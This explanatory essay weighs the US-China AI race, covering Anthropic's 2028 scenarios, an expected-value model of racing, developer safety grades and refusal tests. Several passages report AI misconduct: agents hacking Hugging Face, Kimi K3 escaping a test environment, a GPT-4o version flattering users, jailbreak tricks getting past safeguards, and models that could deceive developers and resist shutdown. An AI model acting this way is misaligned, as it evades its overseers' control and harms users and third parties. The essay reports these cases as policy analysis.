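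In 2024, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share the economic benefits with countries that joined it, until its rivals preferred to accept the same offer. This could take years, and the coalition would have to keep its lead throughout. If China led instead, it would also have to stay ahead that long, but with fewer chips, so it might lose the lead within months once American companies resumed normal development.

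### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper avoids part of Branwen's objection because it aims for a lead that lasts, rather than a single victory. It compares two possible versions of 2028:

| | Washington tightens controls | Washington leaves the gaps open |
|---|---|---|
| Models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
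| Chips | Enforcement increasingly blocks smuggling and the use of American chips abroad | Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips |
| Use of AI | American AI supports the world economy, and Chinese companies sell mainly to a few autocracies | China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap models and data centres abroad |
| Security | American defenders remove many of the weaknesses that Chinese hackers use | Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in most countries |
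| Rules | Democracies set them and can bargain with Beijing | Beijing has much more influence over them |

The paper's introduction raises the possibility of China overtaking the United States, but in the detailed version of the second scenario, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones. China gains its advantage by using its models more widely.

Anthropic prefers the first scenario mainly because of the risk of repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of their work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control the population. It also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would bring leads in other fields.

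The paper also argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It argues that a lead of one or two years would give American developers time to be careful and Washington more influence in safety talks with China.

Anthropic asks the government to pursue that lead by closing the gaps in export controls, acting against distillation and promoting American AI abroad. Washington has since blocked much of the access to chips through rental.

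All three policies would also help Anthropic's business by leaving its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, making its models harder to copy and helping it win foreign customers. The paper does not mention this commercial interest. Its claims about chips have independent support, but its claim that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful is much less certain.

### The case against racing

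Rendall and colleagues consider a race dangerous because the other side might win, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI.

A government might attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if the rival couldn't do so. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would usually hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a race would add to the tension over Taiwan. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, sees more danger in a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and argues that faster, more open development could be safer. Her argument depends on openness, which governments are less likely to allow in a close race.

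Loss of control could happen in any country because the cause is technical. Developers reward a model for what it does and cannot be sure what goals it learns. A capable enough model with the wrong goals could deceive its developers and resist being switched off. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but current models already break rules to complete tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that this mattered more than the dispute between Washington and Beijing over whose models to use. Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reported that Kimi K3 later broke out of a test environment too.

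Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how much worse a rival's success would be and how much danger the race would add. Let w be the chance that the West is first and r the chance that whoever is first loses control. Count a controlled Western success as 1, a controlled success by the rival as v, and loss of control as 0. Then

expected value = (1 − r) × (w + (1 − w) × v)

Suppose that careful development gives the West an 80% chance of being first and a 5% risk of losing control, and that racing raises the chance of being first to 95%. Racing is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control stays below these limits:

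| Value of a rival's success (v) | Highest risk at which racing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0, as bad as losing control | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.9, almost as good as Western success | 6% |

The inputs are invented, but they show why people who agree about the technology can disagree about the race. Someone who considers permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party as bad as extinction can accept a much larger risk of losing control of AI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might tolerate a risk above 10% for this reason.

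American control would have its own dangers. If AI can replace the people a dictator needs, it can also replace those an American president needs, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The United States has elections, courts and a free press to prevent this, but they might work less well against a government that no longer needed many people to obey it. Military use is a more immediate concern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

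The idea of a race has also been useful in lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a 2017 episode in which Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that the bill would help China take the lead. Companies also use the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites it in favour of export controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

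The competition is real despite the lobbying around it, since Chinese models are within about a year of American ones. The claim that Beijing is hurrying to build advanced AI first is weaker, but Rendall and colleagues fear that American policy could make it true.

### How careful are the two sides?

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The earlier grades come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the newer grades for the top three:

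| Developer | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D | Fourth place |
| Z.ai | China | D | Fifth or sixth place |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | Fifth or sixth place |
| xAI | United States | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F |

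The three leading American companies are clearly ahead, but two Chinese companies did better than xAI. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and reward companies for publishing information. All five American companies have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they would do about them, but none of the three Chinese companies has. Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese models, is not in the index. No company scored above C− on its plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

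In tests, American models also refuse harmful requests more often than Chinese models, though the gap has narrowed. In 2025 NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, found that a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's tests in July 2026, refusing most of 30 malicious questions about hacking even when testers used similar tricks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks but had no obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and less often than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, though they did not compare its refusals with those of American models.

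These results come from different models and tests, so they cannot be combined into one score for each country. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026) found that safety results vary with the language, the type of input and the test method. Refusals also protect people less when a model has open weights, because users can remove its safeguards. Most leading Chinese models have open weights and most leading American ones do not, which may matter more than any difference in refusal rates.

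Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and the regulators concentrate on political content. In an interview described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan explains that the rules do not require developers to look for weaknesses by regularly attacking their own models, and instead rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. A major state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged the danger of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

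If a Chinese developer built advanced AI first, outsiders would probably know less about its tests and its emergency plans. Its model would not necessarily be more likely to escape control, since nobody has a reliable way to prevent that.

### Does a close contest make developers careless?

Competition has already affected safety policies. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did. By mid-2026 those three and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that some had made their promises depend on what competitors did.

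Companies also spend less time testing models before release. Brundage reports that they sometimes used to hold a finished model for many months, while by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods explain some of the change, but companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much.

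Most of this pressure probably comes from other American companies, because they are much closer to the leader than Chinese companies are. Suppose the leader slows its progress by 20% to work on safety, while its competitors continue at the leader's former pace. A competitor ten months behind would catch up in 50 months, and one a month behind would catch up in five. If the leader had the 24-month lead over China that Anthropic hopes for, a Chinese company would need ten years to catch up, but an American one would still do so within months.

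A longer lead over China would therefore make developers more careful only if American companies slowed down together or the government made them. Washington could more easily force a slowdown if China were far behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would have the right goals. Trump's acceptance of some guardrails in November makes this use of the lead a little more likely.

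Competition does not always win, though, as OpenAI showed when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Would a Western stall ease the pressure?

A shared slowdown would probably help. Safety researchers would have more time before advanced AI arrived, and companies would gain less by skipping a month of testing, because AI would advance less in that time. But the race would also become closer, so some companies might still be tempted to hurry.

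A stall only in the West would probably increase competitive pressure. If American companies ran short of money, they would have less to spend on safety work that brought in no revenue. As Chinese models caught up, Washington would be more reluctant to add rules. Once funding returned, American companies would have a strong reason to rush.

Chinese companies would not necessarily use the time to be more careful. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also compete with one another, and several people who spoke to the Asia Society argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. An article in Just Security cites the weak safeguards of Chinese models as a reason for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". If the people who spoke to the Asia Society are right, doing so could weaken those safeguards further.

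A Chinese developer in the lead would also be the first to face new dangers. Chinese developers can now learn from American tests and accidents before their own models reach the same level. The rest of the world also benefits when public release is delayed. Selected organisations, for example, could use Mythos Preview to repair their software before the public got a similar model. If a Chinese developer built the next such model and published its weights immediately, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it, but no known Chinese rule would require the next developer to do the same.
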